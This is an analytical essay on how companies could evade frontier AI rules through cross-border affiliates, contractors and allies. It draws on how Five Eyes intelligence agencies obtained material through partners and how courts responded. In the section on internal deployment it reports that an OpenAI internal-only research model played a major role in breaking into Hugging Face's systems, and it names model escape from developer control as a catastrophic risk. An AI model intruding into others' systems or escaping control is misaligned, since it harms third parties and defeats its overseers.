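# How Frontier AI Rules Could Be Evaded Through Cross-Border Partnerships and Outsourcing

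## What frontier AI rules restrict and how work moves across borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by running an enormous computation over text, images and other data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Governments have begun to write rules for these models because they worry that one might help somebody build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack with no human in charge, or escape its developer's control. California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk includes all three.

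Each rule is made by one state or, in the European Union's case, a group of states, but the work of making and using a frontier model can be spread across many countries. A company that is barred from taking some step at home could ask a subsidiary, a hired laboratory, a cloud firm or a friendly government to take it elsewhere. Nussbaum (2023) raised this worry early, in *Offshore*, which compared AI with offshore finance. Nussbaum imagined a firm that wants to sell election misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country, which the firm's home law forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from an Irish firm and runs it in a rented Brazilian data centre. The training data comes from a country with weak privacy law, and the profits go to Guernsey. The home regulator sees very little of this, and each foreign regulator sees one piece that may look harmless.

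### The stages of development

A law can take hold of a frontier model at any of four stages: training, evaluation, internal use and release.

A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. Lawmakers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is more than 10^26 operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Later training that adjusts the model's behaviour counts towards the total, so a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a first run and 3 × 10^25 on further training has made a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26. Engineers need only a network connection to the chips to start and supervise a run, which export-control lawyers call remote access. They can work in one country while the chips are in a second and the chips' owner has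 its headquarters in a third. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that foreign data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

Evaluation means testing a model's abilities, including dangerous ones, and its tendencies. Both developers and outside bodies do this testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An evaluator needs either a connection to the model or a copy of its weights, and can work with either one from almost anywhere. Under California's statute, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for evaluation or further development.

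After training a model, developers often use it only internally before release, sometimes for a long time. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available exclusively within the company that developed it, and identifies automated AI research as one of its most consequential uses. Internal deployment can also cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), gave the broadest confirmed role in the break-in to an "internal-only research model". At a multinational developer, internal use may also extend to offices and subsidiaries in a dozen countries. Among the frameworks compared in *Internal Deployment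 Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), California's and New York's have the most explicit provisions on internal use. Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use is still unsettled. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four readings under which it would, along with the objections to them.

The European Commission's examples of ways to release a model, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include a programming interface, a public download, a cloud service, a phone app and a copy on the customer's own machines. The form matters for enforcement because a developer that offers a model through an interface keeps the weights and can cut a customer off, while one that publishes the weights cannot recall them. The company that signs the contract with users may also be separate from the one that trained the model and based in another country.

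In its broad sense, "deployment" covers both internal use and release, since both make a model available for use. But California's statute defines "deploy" only as making a model available to third parties, and it deals with internal use in separate provisions.

The stages differ in how easily they move. Nussbaum pointed to merchant ships, which owners register in Panama or Liberia under "flags of convenience" to escape stricter rules, and argued that digital assets would probably be even harder to keep under one country's rules. That seems right for weights and network access. It fits training less well, because a frontier run needs many scarce chips in one or a few very large buildings with enough power to run them, and those buildings can't be moved.

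### Connecting factors, partners and circumvention

In law, a connecting factor is a fact that brings an activity under a country's law. For AI, the usual connecting factors are where the work happens, where the company has its headquarters and where the users are. Suppose a developer has its headquarters in country A, trains in country B and sells to users in country C. If A's law applies based on headquarters, B's on place of work and C's on users, the developer is subject to all three. If A's law instead applies based on place of work, B's on users and C's on headquarters, the developer is subject to none of them, even though its operations are the same.

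Companies do argue in court over where their conduct took place. Google, facing a claim under Illinois's biometric data statute, argued that the relevant conduct had occurred in the cloud and on remote servers, outside the statute's reach. The judge refused to dismiss the case, relying on the facts that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives this example in its study of how firms might minimise their duties under the EU's AI Act.

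Lawmakers must also decide whether to regulate by model or by developer. Most frontier rules apply once a model exceeds a certain size. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an alternative that covers the whole organisation once its total spending on research or computing passes a set amount. This approach is harder to evade by adjusting a single model, but lawmakers must define which entities count as part of the organisation.

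A partner here is any separate body abroad that does part of the work: an affiliate, a contractor, a cloud provider, a research institute or an allied government. An affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, and California's definition also includes control through intermediaries. The California statute uses this definition at least when deciding who counts as a large developer, because it adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. A regulator's leverage depends heavily on the kind of partner. It can press a parent company at home to control its foreign subsidiary. A contractor with other customers is harder to reach, and an allied government mostly answers to its own voters and courts.

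Circumvention means arranging an activity so that a rule does not apply, even though the result lawmakers wanted to prevent still occurs. It may be lawful or unlawful. The EU's legislators used the word in a recital to the AI Act to explain why the Act should cover some providers established outside the EU. An anti-circumvention clause extends a rule to arrangements that would otherwise defeat it.

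### Cooperation, relocation, avoidance and evasion

Public debate about AI companies "going offshore" tends to conflate several kinds of conduct with very different legal standing. They are easier to distinguish with a hypothetical in which country A requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP on its territory and country B requires none.

Ordinary international cooperation is the most common kind of cross-border work and the easiest to damage with a careless rule. For example, a developer in country A obtains its licence, trains its model at home and sends it to a government laboratory in country B, where chemists test whether it could help someone make a nerve agent. Regulators in both countries receive the results. The foreign partner has done sensitive work, but nobody has obtained anything that A's law was meant to keep from them.

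A developer relocates lawfully when it openly moves its headquarters, staff and computing to B, trains there under B's law and gives up its business in A. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) predicts such moves by developers that find safety audits too burdensome. Companies have used this prospect to argue against regulation, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an OpenAI warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would move AI development to places with minimal oversight.

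Initial coin offerings, which are sales of digital tokens to raise money, are a possible parallel for AI companies moving abroad to avoid regulation. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether issuers turned to Europe after US regulators signalled in July 2017 that securities law could apply to them. The paper treats such a shift as plausible because token sales were mobile by design and cheap to move, though it allows for other explanations. A frontier developer is harder and more expensive to move. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive could stop a departure with its existing powers, using export controls to hold back large numbers of chips and other legislation to block the necessary payments. The argument is persuasive for a wholesale move, but it is weaker for a company that stays in the United States and has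 a partner do one part of the work on chips already abroad, so partnerships deserve more attention than departures.

The developer can lawfully avoid the statute by staying in A while its affiliate in B carries out the training run and sends back the finished weights. The statute covers runs on A's territory, and the company truthfully tells the regulator that this one took place in B. The developer can then run an unlicensed model in A, even though it is exactly the kind of model that worried A's parliament.

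Yew and colleagues call conduct in this region "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. They list a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent and makes economic sense. On the economics, they cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs, against fines that can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A cost of €400,000 would hardly move a frontier developer to reorganise itself, though a ban or a long delay might. Yew and colleagues acknowledge finding little documented avoision of the AI Act so far, and they rest much of their case on analogies from other fields. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) likewise expects firms to shift functions across organisational and national boundaries as their duties grow, which it regards as rational. Both works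 give good reasons to expect avoidance, but these are weaker than evidence that it has happened.

Now suppose A's parliament amends the statute to also cover runs that a domestic company orders abroad. The developer orders one without a licence and tells the regulator that its affiliate acted independently. This is unlawful evasion. The chips, the affiliate and the model are the same as before, but the law now covers the run and the developer has made a false statement about it.

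An official who calls avoidance "evasion" accuses people of an offence they have not committed, and may try to prosecute them when the remedy is to amend the law. Relocation is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the lawmakers wanted. If they wanted to protect A's residents from an unlicensed product, a developer that leaves and stops selling there has met that aim. But if they wanted to stop anyone from building such a model, moving defeats their aim as thoroughly as using the affiliate did.

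### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on providers of general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency laws for frontier developers, compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US federal government controls exports of advanced chips. In June 2026 it also used an export control directive to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, according to CSIS. Rules that would slow or block frontier development remain proposals. Senate negotiators want the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive called for legislated speed limits in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to pause or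 slow development within the United States alone. Licensing is an older proposal, which OpenAI supported in 2023.

The consequences of evasion depend on which of these rules is evaded. A developer that evades a transparency law deprives the public of documents and warnings, while one that evades a pause builds the model the pause was meant to delay. A pause in only one country, with no agreement abroad, leaves the most room for evasion through a foreign partner.

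### The central question and its precedent

A company bound by a rule may try to obtain the forbidden result through a partner. *AI regulation*, an article on regulatory competition and capture, models part of this problem as a three-step game. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or try to escape through arbitrage. Finally, the government either tolerates some escape or extends its rules across borders. The possible outcomes range from full compliance to the company's exit. The model does not focus on the partner, which has its own interests and legal system and may want the work for itself.

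There is almost no case law on evading AI rules across borders. There is plenty on shipping and offshore finance, but in those fields the owner usually moves its own ship or money to a place with lenient rules. Intelligence sharing is a closer comparison. An agency's own law forbids it to collect certain information, but a foreign agency outside that law can collect it, and the two have a standing arrangement to exchange what they gather. Critics have long accused members of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) of using such exchanges to get around limits at home. Judges have ruled on parts of that accusation, leaks and lawsuits have exposed internal documents, and legislatures have spent decades amending the rules, so researchers can check which safeguards worked.

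The comparison is limited because intelligence agencies are part of the state and answer to ministers and oversight committees, while most frontier developers are private companies competing for customers. An intelligence report also conveys only particular facts, whereas model weights can be copied and run repeatedly, so a court ruling years after the exchange would repair much less of the damage from sharing weights.

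## How intelligence agencies got through partners what they could not collect themselves

### The UKUSA agreement and the Five Eyes

In 1941, Britain and the United States began sharing signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. They put the arrangement in writing in March 1946 in the UKUSA agreement, whose text stayed secret until 2010. Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined on better terms than other outside countries received, and the five became known as the Five Eyes. The main American agency is the National Security Agency (NSA), and its British counterpart is the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ).

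Under the agreement, the partners share everything unless one of them asks for an exception. The 1955 version provided for exchanging raw intercepts as well as finished reports "continuously, currently and without request". *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) quotes that phrase and describes later records that the NSA released after a lawsuit. By 1985 GCHQ had direct access to NSA computer systems. When NSA staff reviewed the exchange in 1993, they found no single document that described it in enough detail. They thought listing everything they shared would take too many working hours, so they proposed listing the exceptions instead. Ministers could know even less. David Lange, a former prime minister of New Zealand, said he had learned only from a book that his country belonged to an integrated international network.

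Governments have ordinary reasons for sharing on this scale. Charles Farr, a senior British security official, told a court in 2014 that no government was likely to obtain all the intelligence it needs through its own activities. Most exchanges under UKUSA are probably unrelated to evading any country's law.

### Laws on collecting and laws on receiving

Interception laws mostly regulate the act of interception. In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) required a warrant, normally signed by a minister, before an agency could intercept communications. That requirement did not apply when the NSA intercepted them and handed over the results. Both sides accepted this in *Liberty v The Government Communications Headquarters* (2014), which human rights groups brought before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the specialist court for complaints about surveillance. For material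 from allies, the agencies relied on broader statutes that let them obtain information they needed for their functions. Those statutes also required internal arrangements to prevent unnecessary collection, but the agencies kept the details secret.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA target foreigners it reasonably believes are outside the United States. RIPA protects a British resident of Manchester against GCHQ, but the same person is an eligible target for the NSA. Even an email between two people in Britain may pass through the United States. If the NSA lawfully collects it there and gives it to GCHQ, neither agency has broken its own country's interception law, although no British minister has signed a warrant. Country A's licensing statute for training runs had the same gap in the earlier example.

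Agencies can obtain material through a partner in four ways, and each tends to leave out a different safeguard.

An agency can ask a partner to intercept a particular person's communications without getting a warrant, so no judge or minister at home has to decide beforehand that the intrusion is justified. The British government conceded before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that an agency would act unlawfully if it made such a request deliberately to avoid the warrant requirement. But the concession depends on the agency's motive. The government maintained that an agency could still have legitimate reasons to ask, such as lacking the technical means to intercept the messages itself.

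A partner can also send material without a request. The receiving agency then never chooses a target, so nothing prompts anyone to seek a warrant. The only protections left are the rules for storing, using and deleting what arrives. The Dutch services were in this position in 2014. Dutch law barred them from intercepting undersea fibre-optic cables, but not from receiving what foreign agencies had taken from them. The Dutch review committee let the practice continue, according to *Unanswered Questions* (2018), a report by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups. The committee reasoned that the services often could not know how a partner had obtained something, and could not reasonably demand an explanation each time. It also found no agreed international norm against tapping cables and nothing in Dutch law about the exchange.

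An agency that searches a partner's raw bulk data may not choose a target until it already has the data, so the safeguard at risk is the limit on searches. GCHQ staff who searched their own bulk intercepts needed extra ministerial approval to look for a person known to be in the British Islands, and it was unclear whether that limit also covered data from the NSA. Partners' searches of NSA data pose the same problem for Americans. The NSA "minimises" data to protect Americans' identities, but an NSA directive revised in 2015 dealt with partners' access to data sets that might not have gone through this process. Partners could see only what the NSA had marked as releasable to them, but Kim and Perlin question how the NSA could apply that restriction to data that nobody had evaluated.

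Finally, two agencies can run a facility together, with one supplying the site and the other the equipment or search terms. This arrangement weakens outside inspection the most, because each country's inspectors have authority over their own agency and perhaps none over the partner's staff in the same building. INCLO cites press reports of leaked documents about RAMPART-A, an NSA programme in which 13 foreign partners gave access to cables and hosted American equipment. Each party could reach the raw intercepts directly.

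### GCHQ and the PRISM and Upstream programmes

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Some concerned the NSA programmes PRISM, which obtains communications from internet companies, and Upstream, which intercepts them in transit. Journalists alleged that GCHQ had used PRISM to read people's communications without the authorisation British law required.

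On 17 July, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, nine members of both Houses with access to secret material, issued its *Statement on GCHQ's Alleged Interception of Communications under the US PRISM Programme* (2013), which called the allegation "unfounded" on the evidence they had seen. GCHQ had given them a list of the counter-terrorist operations for which it had obtained American intelligence. It had also listed everyone monitored in this way whom it believed to be in Britain or had identified as a British national, with the email addresses or other search terms it had used to request intelligence and the warrants and authorisations for each. The members read the formal agreements and a selection of the resulting reports, questioned GCHQ's director and spoke to the NSA. They found that a minister had already signed a warrant in every case where GCHQ had sought information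 from the United States.

This is the best evidence in GCHQ's favour, because it rests on actual targets and actual warrants. In the UK Government's *Foreign Secretary responds to Intelligence and Security Committee statement on GCHQ*, William Hague, the Foreign Secretary, welcomed it and said the committee had "cleared" GCHQ of illegal activity. The inquiry was narrower than "cleared" suggests. The members described no check on material that the NSA had sent unasked, or on searches of bulk data, and the list of individuals left out foreigners abroad. Most of the evidence came from GCHQ itself, and no lawyer argued the other side. The members also thought Parliament's framework for access to private communications needed further examination. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2014) kept the qualification "from the evidence seen" when it returned to the subject in its annual report.

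The committee also left open whether GCHQ's internal rules required the warrants or they happened to be in place. The claimants in *Liberty v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2015) made this criticism, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal agreed.

Sir Anthony May, the Interception of Communications Commissioner, issued a second denial. He was a former appeal judge who inspected the agencies' use of warrants. In his report for 2013, he asked whether British agencies circumvented domestic oversight by receiving intercepts about British citizens from US agencies that the British agencies could not lawfully have acquired at home, and he answered "No". He assumed that the Americans had acquired the material lawfully. He acknowledged that in many cases a British agency could not have got the same information by its own interception. The agencies sometimes applied RIPA's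 tests of necessity and proportionality to foreign material by analogy. May was reviewing this practice at their request, though he thought the review might fall outside his legal remit.

The agencies' actual rules became public through the Liberty case. The government confirmed that GCHQ had received information from PRISM but would neither confirm nor deny anything else, including whether it had received information from Upstream. The judges therefore reasoned from assumed facts. After a closed hearing, the government agreed to publish a summary of its policy on asking foreign governments for unanalysed intercepts.

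An agency could make such a request in two situations:

- A minister had already issued a RIPA warrant that covered the target, the agency could not obtain the communications under that warrant without foreign help, and the request was necessary and proportionate.
- No such warrant existed, but the request was necessary and proportionate and did not amount to deliberate circumvention of RIPA, for example because the agency could not technically intercept the communications. The Secretary of State had to decide on any such request personally.

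The summary also suggests that, for a British citizen abroad, the warrant the committee found in place may not have mentioned any individual. A relevant warrant could name the target, but it could also be a bulk warrant, under which GCHQ intercepted large volumes of traffic, as long as the accompanying certificate described material that included the target's communications. For someone known to be in the British Islands, an agency needed a further modification of the certificate.

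Privacy International's *Snowden Vindicated*, which the campaign group published while the case was pending, went further. It argued that GCHQ could take raw bulk data from the NSA without a warrant and then search it for people in Britain without the usual limit on such searches. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment supports only part of this. The judges accepted the government's statement that no agency had ever made a request without a warrant. They also accepted that the agencies applied the same internal rules to intercepts from allies, requested or not, as to their own. But they found that the limit on searching for people in Britain might not apply after a warrantless request, and they wanted a procedure to deal with this. In 2015 they ruled that the arrangements for receiving intercepts had been unlawful until the government disclosed these rules.

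### The Canadian case, Re X

The Canadian record is clearer because a judge, Richard Mosley, discovered that officials had left him with a false impression and questioned them about it. His 2013 ruling, *Redacted Amended Further Reasons for Order*, usually cited as *Re X*, sets out the facts.

Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSEC, could not direct its foreign intelligence work at Canadians anywhere. It could help the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) collect intelligence on Canadians, but only within the limits that bound CSIS, which needed a judge's warrant for intrusive methods in Canada. In 2007 CSIS applied for a warrant that would also cover people abroad. James Abbott, a CSEC official, said in an affidavit that CSEC would ask allied agencies to help intercept communications. Justice Edmond Blanchard refused to authorise the foreign part because he had no power to approve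 activities that would breach other countries' sovereignty. A year later, government lawyers advised CSIS that it needed no warrant to ask an ally to intercept communications.

CSIS returned to court in January 2009 to seek a warrant against two Canadians who were about to travel. This time it said that all the interception would take place from within Canada using Canadian government equipment, and Abbott's new affidavit did not mention the allies. Mosley granted the warrant on that basis and gave his full reasons on 4 May. CSEC made the first request to an ally on 7 May. In September, CSIS managers told all branches in a memorandum that using the allies' collection systems would be "the norm".

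The omission came to light in 2013 through the commissioner who reviewed CSEC's work. He noticed that the evidence about allies in the 2007 affidavit was missing from the later one, and he recommended that CSIS give the court more information. He did not think the agencies had broken the law, because he accepted their argument that allies act within their own legal frameworks. Mosley read the public version of his report and summoned the agencies' lawyers. Abbott then testified that he and the lawyers had "crafted" his evidence to exclude any reference to allies. The government conceded that CSIS had not disclosed its plans in any of the applications, but argued that the plans were irrelevant because the court had no authority over dealings with foreign agencies.

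Mosley rejected that argument. Before granting a warrant, a judge had to consider whether other investigative methods would suffice, and CSIS believed it had another method available. Mosley was also concerned about what an ally might do with a Canadian's details, including detaining that person. He found that officials had deliberately withheld information from the court, breaching the duty of candour that binds a party when nobody opposes it in court. In his view, the agencies had used the warrants as "protective cover" for activities that the court had never authorised, and CSIS had no legal power to make the requests. An AI regulator who approves a training plan based on the developer's own description could be misled in the same way if that description is accurate about the work at home but omits the work abroad.

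The practice was common. Canada's review body for CSIS counted 35 warrants of this type, plus seven supplemental ones, in the period it examined. It reported that CSIS used help from its Five Eyes partners in almost every case. Redactions hide how many people this affected and much of what the agencies gained.

In its *Redacted Reasons for Judgment by the Court* (2014), the Federal Court of Appeal of Canada upheld the finding on candour but also recorded that CSIS had sought allied help only when it held a warrant of this type. CSEC had kept to the warrant's duration and conditions. A judge had therefore examined the grounds for investigating each target, but not the decision to give that person's details to foreign agencies.

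### The NSA's search terms in Germany

In Germany, the concern was that the host agency had collected information for its ally that it should not have. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, intercepted satellite communications at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, and about four in five of the search terms it used there came from the NSA. These "selectors" were phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers. BND staff fetched them from an NSA server in Wiesbaden and returned the results to the same server. According to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the NSA supplied about 7.8 million internet identifiers and 690,000 phone numbers from 2002 to 2013. That is about 2,000 new selectors a day, too many for anyone to judge each one carefully.

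In April 2015 *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had apparently spied on European and German targets for years with the BND's knowledge. Opposition leaders accused the government of treason, although there was no clear evidence yet that the BND had deliberately helped. The BND had found about 2,000 suspect selectors itself. Packet Storm's *NSA Spied On EU Politicians And Companies With Help From German Intelligence*, a second-hand account based on German press reports, says the parliamentary inquiry pointed to as many as 40,000 aimed at European and German interests. It also says the BND merely asked the NSA to keep its requests within the two countries' anti-terrorism agreement, because it feared it would lose American intelligence if there were a controversy. If that is right, the BND's dependence on its partner made it less willing to enforce the rules.

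These numbers do not show how many people the agencies spied on. One person may have several phone numbers and email addresses, and the disputed lists included selectors that the BND had rejected.

Members of the inquiry wanted to see the list, but the government refused and instead appointed Kurt Graulich, a former federal administrative judge, to examine the selectors and report without naming individual targets. In an interview in *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND*, Rosemarie Will told him that the government had chosen and paid him against the opposition's wishes. His report to the Bundestag, the German parliament, also covers conversations with the people who had drawn up the BND's own list of 2,000, with its data protection officer and with the Chancellery.

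Germany's data protection commissioner also had trouble inspecting Bad Aibling. She complained in a leaked report that the BND had repeatedly and unlawfully restricted her oversight powers, according to the news site Netzpolitik's *Secret Report German Federal Intelligence Service BND Violates Laws by the Dozen*. The NSA's liaison unit at Bad Aibling did not recognise her authority.

### Whether allies spy on each other's citizens on request

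The popular claim that the Five Eyes agencies spy on each other's citizens on request is partly documented. Canada almost routinely asked its allies to intercept the communications of Canadians abroad. GCHQ asked the United States for intelligence on people in Britain and on British nationals, according to the list it gave the Intelligence and Security Committee. But Canadian and British officials held warrants when they made these requests. The record shows that an agency deceived a court in Canada, but not that the agencies generally traded surveillance without warrants.

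The allies' formal commitments also point against such a trade. The 1946 agreement dealt with "foreign" communications, which it defined to exclude those of Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States. The allies have also long agreed to treat each other's citizens as their own when applying their domestic laws. But each remains free to put its national interest first, as Abbott acknowledged in the Canadian proceedings.

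Larger claims rest on inference. An NSA paper prepared for President Clinton in 1997 includes the line "Some GCHQ [REDACTED] exist solely to satisfy NSA tasking", which Kim and Perlin consider a stark suggestion of outsourcing. The line probably refers to work that GCHQ did for the NSA, but it does not reveal whose communications were involved, and allies can divide up work without evading any law. After anonymous interviews with current and former intelligence staff, INCLO suspects that agencies rarely apply both countries' restrictions when one collects for the other. In an essay that the NSA cleared for release and Privacy International quotes, a former employee of the agency wrote that the other four governments receive by default everything the NSA collects. If that is even roughly true, those governments must receive a good deal of information about their own citizens without asking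 for it, though no public figure shows how much.

Other allegations remain unproved. Journalists reported that New Zealand's signals agency, which is barred from spying on New Zealanders, had asked the NSA to intercept a reporter's calls and uncover the reporter's confidential sources. The country's Inspector General was still investigating when INCLO published its report in 2018. There is also no public proof that GCHQ ever asked for raw intercepts without a warrant, though the denial depends heavily on the agencies' own evidence. In any case, an agency whose allies send it raw intercepts by default has less need to request them, and a ban on improper requests would not cover material sent without a request.

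## What courts and legislatures did about intelligence sharing

Courts and legislatures have responded to these practices in five ways. A British tribunal got the government to publish its secret rules. The United States, and later Britain, barred agencies from asking others to do what the agencies may not do themselves. The European Court of Human Rights required safeguards for material received from abroad. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court restricted cooperation itself, and Canada's parliament legalised surveillance abroad under a judge's control. None of these measures covers every way of obtaining material through a partner, and the most common gap is material that an ally sends unasked.

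### Publication of the British rules

The claimants in the Liberty case relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them only "in accordance with the law", which the European court reads to mean that people must be able to learn, in general terms, when the state may do so. A rule kept secret within the agencies fails that test, however strict it is.

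The court expects the law on a state's own interception to set out, among other things, whom an agency may target, for how long, and when it must destroy the results. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Liberty/Privacy No 2* (2014), the first of the two main judgments in the case, required less when another state had done the intercepting. Rules had to exist, the public needed an adequate indication of their content, and somebody had to oversee them properly, but they did not have to be in a statute or even in a published code.

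The judges heard five days of public argument in July 2014 and then examined the actual rules in a closed hearing. The claimants could not attend the closed hearing, so a barrister who assists the Tribunal pressed for disclosure on their behalf. The government agreed to publish the summary of its policy on requests, and expanded it after the claimants criticised it. On 5 December the judges held that the arrangements were lawful, partly because of what the government had just disclosed. Two months later they ruled on the period before the disclosure, declaring that the regime had contravened Articles 8 or 10 (Article 10 protects free expression) but "now complies" (quoted in American Society of International Law (ASIL), 2015).

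GCHQ did not have to stop receiving any intelligence. In *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*, Simonsen (2015) called it "an extraordinary result" that two paragraphs of internal policy could satisfy the Convention, since they amounted to little more than a promise not to circumvent RIPA deliberately. The criticism that this policy barely restrained the agencies is hard to answer. The government maintained that no agency had ever made a request without a warrant, so the new public rule described what the agencies said they already did.

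Publication still had some value. Privacy International's *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal* credits the ruling to revelations made during the case, which inquiries by Parliament and the Commissioner had not produced. In 2016 the Home Office put the rules into a public code of practice, so the agencies could no longer change them in private.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2015) then examined whether the agencies had handled the claimants' communications unlawfully. It found for two organisations, Amnesty International and South Africa's Legal Resources Centre, but both breaches concerned messages that GCHQ had intercepted itself. The other claimants received "no determination", which could mean either that GCHQ had not intercepted their communications or that it had done so lawfully.

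### Bans on asking somebody else

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, contains the main executive rules for American intelligence agencies. Under section 2.12, no agency may "participate in or request any person to undertake activities forbidden by this Order". Section 2.5, for instance, covers techniques that would need a warrant in a criminal investigation. Before an agency uses one against an American abroad, the Attorney General must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Without that finding, the NSA may not tap the person's phone, and section 2.12 bars it from asking GCHQ to do so. "Any person" is also broad enough to cover a private company or a hired investigator.

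The ban does not cover receiving information that an agency did not request. Human Rights Watch's *US Intelligence-Sharing Shouldn't Sidestep Privacy Protections* cites a written question that Senator Ron Wyden put to Mike Pompeo in January 2017, shortly before Pompeo became director of the CIA. Wyden noted that the CIA could receive foreign surveillance of Americans, both targeted and bulk, as long as it had not asked for it. Human Rights Watch concludes that the agencies can "sit back and receive such data". That is a little too strong, because section 2.3 lets agencies keep and circulate information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. But those procedures may permit agencies to keep any foreign intelligence, which is a broad category, and section 2.3 does not require that the agency could lawfully have collected the information itself.

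Enforcement is weaker still. Under Section 3.7(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so an American whose calls an ally intercepted at the NSA's improper request could not sue under it. A president can also amend or revoke the order without Congress. Compliance depends on agency lawyers, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, who do most of their oversight in secret.

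*Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 9* (2016), fully in force since September 2018, bars anyone in the United Kingdom from asking foreign authorities to intercept the communications of a person believed to be in the British Islands unless the requester already has a targeted warrant. The warrant must be either to intercept that person's communications or to select them for examination from material collected in bulk. Under the same Act, a minister's decision to issue such a warrant normally also needs a judge's approval, a requirement known as the "double lock".

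Section 9 improves on the rule disclosed in the Liberty case, which depended on the agency's motive. Section 9 depends instead on where the requester believes the target will be, and it has no exception for interception that is technically impossible from Britain. It binds private persons as well as agencies, and covers requests made on their behalf. An inspector can check compliance by looking for a warrant dated before the request.

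The wording leaves out a British citizen who is in Paris and does not mention unrequested intercepts. It also refers to a request "to carry out" interception, which does not obviously include asking for intercepts that a partner already holds.

British judges have since narrowed section 9 further. EncroChat was an encrypted phone service with an estimated 9,000 users in Britain, and the National Crime Agency (NCA) believed that only criminals used it. French and Dutch investigators intercepted its messages from 1 April to 11 June 2020, and British prosecutors obtained the data from British devices through a European Investigation Order, a formal request between EU judicial systems. Several defendants argued that section 9 had required a targeted interception warrant. In *SF and Ors v NCA* (2023), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal agreed that Parliament had meant section 9 to stop British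 authorities from getting around the interception rules by asking foreign authorities to intercept for them. But it held that section 9 did not apply to requests under formal mutual assistance arrangements, which section 10 governs.

A second restriction followed in September 2024, when the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal and approved a reading under which section 9 covers only interception that would need a targeted interception warrant if done in Britain. Section 9 therefore does not cover messages taken from storage, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, is a senior judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers.

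The case is weak evidence that agencies can avoid section 9 whenever they want. The NCA had a different warrant, for interfering with equipment. Leveson had approved it, and the Tribunal found that the agency had been candid when it applied. The judges also had a practical reason to read the section narrowly. Evidence gathered under a targeted interception warrant is inadmissible in British courts, so the defendants' reading would have kept the messages out of their trials.

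Part of the judges' reasoning is more troubling for anyone drafting a ban on requests, because a partner who knows about an operation in advance can ask for its results without asking anyone to carry it out. When they considered the regulations on European Investigation Orders, the judges described the British request as one for "the fruits of an investigation", not for an investigative measure. Yet prosecutors sent the order on 11 March 2020, three weeks before the interception began, and NCA officers had already attended two meetings in the Netherlands where they discussed the French operation.

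### Equal safeguards for material from abroad

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the British arrangements in *Big Brother Watch* in September 2018, and its Grand Chamber of 17 judges reheard the case and ruled again in May 2021. The court's judgments bind the members of the Council of Europe, which include Britain but no other Five Eyes country.

Both times the judges found that Britain's system for obtaining intercepts from foreign agencies complied with the Convention, by 12 votes to 5 in the Grand Chamber. They applied conditions that go further than the Liberty judgment. A state that asks for foreign intercepts must have clear public rules on when it may ask, and effective guarantees against using requests to get around its own law. The safeguards the court had developed for examining, storing, passing on and destroying a state's own intercepts also apply to the material it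 receives. An independent body must supervise the system.

The Grand Chamber also held that an agency that cannot tell whether shared material came from interception must apply the safeguards to anything that might be an intercept. Not knowing the source had protected agencies for years before the ruling. The British government had told the Tribunal that asking the NSA whether each item came from interception would be impracticable, and the Dutch review committee had accepted a similar argument.

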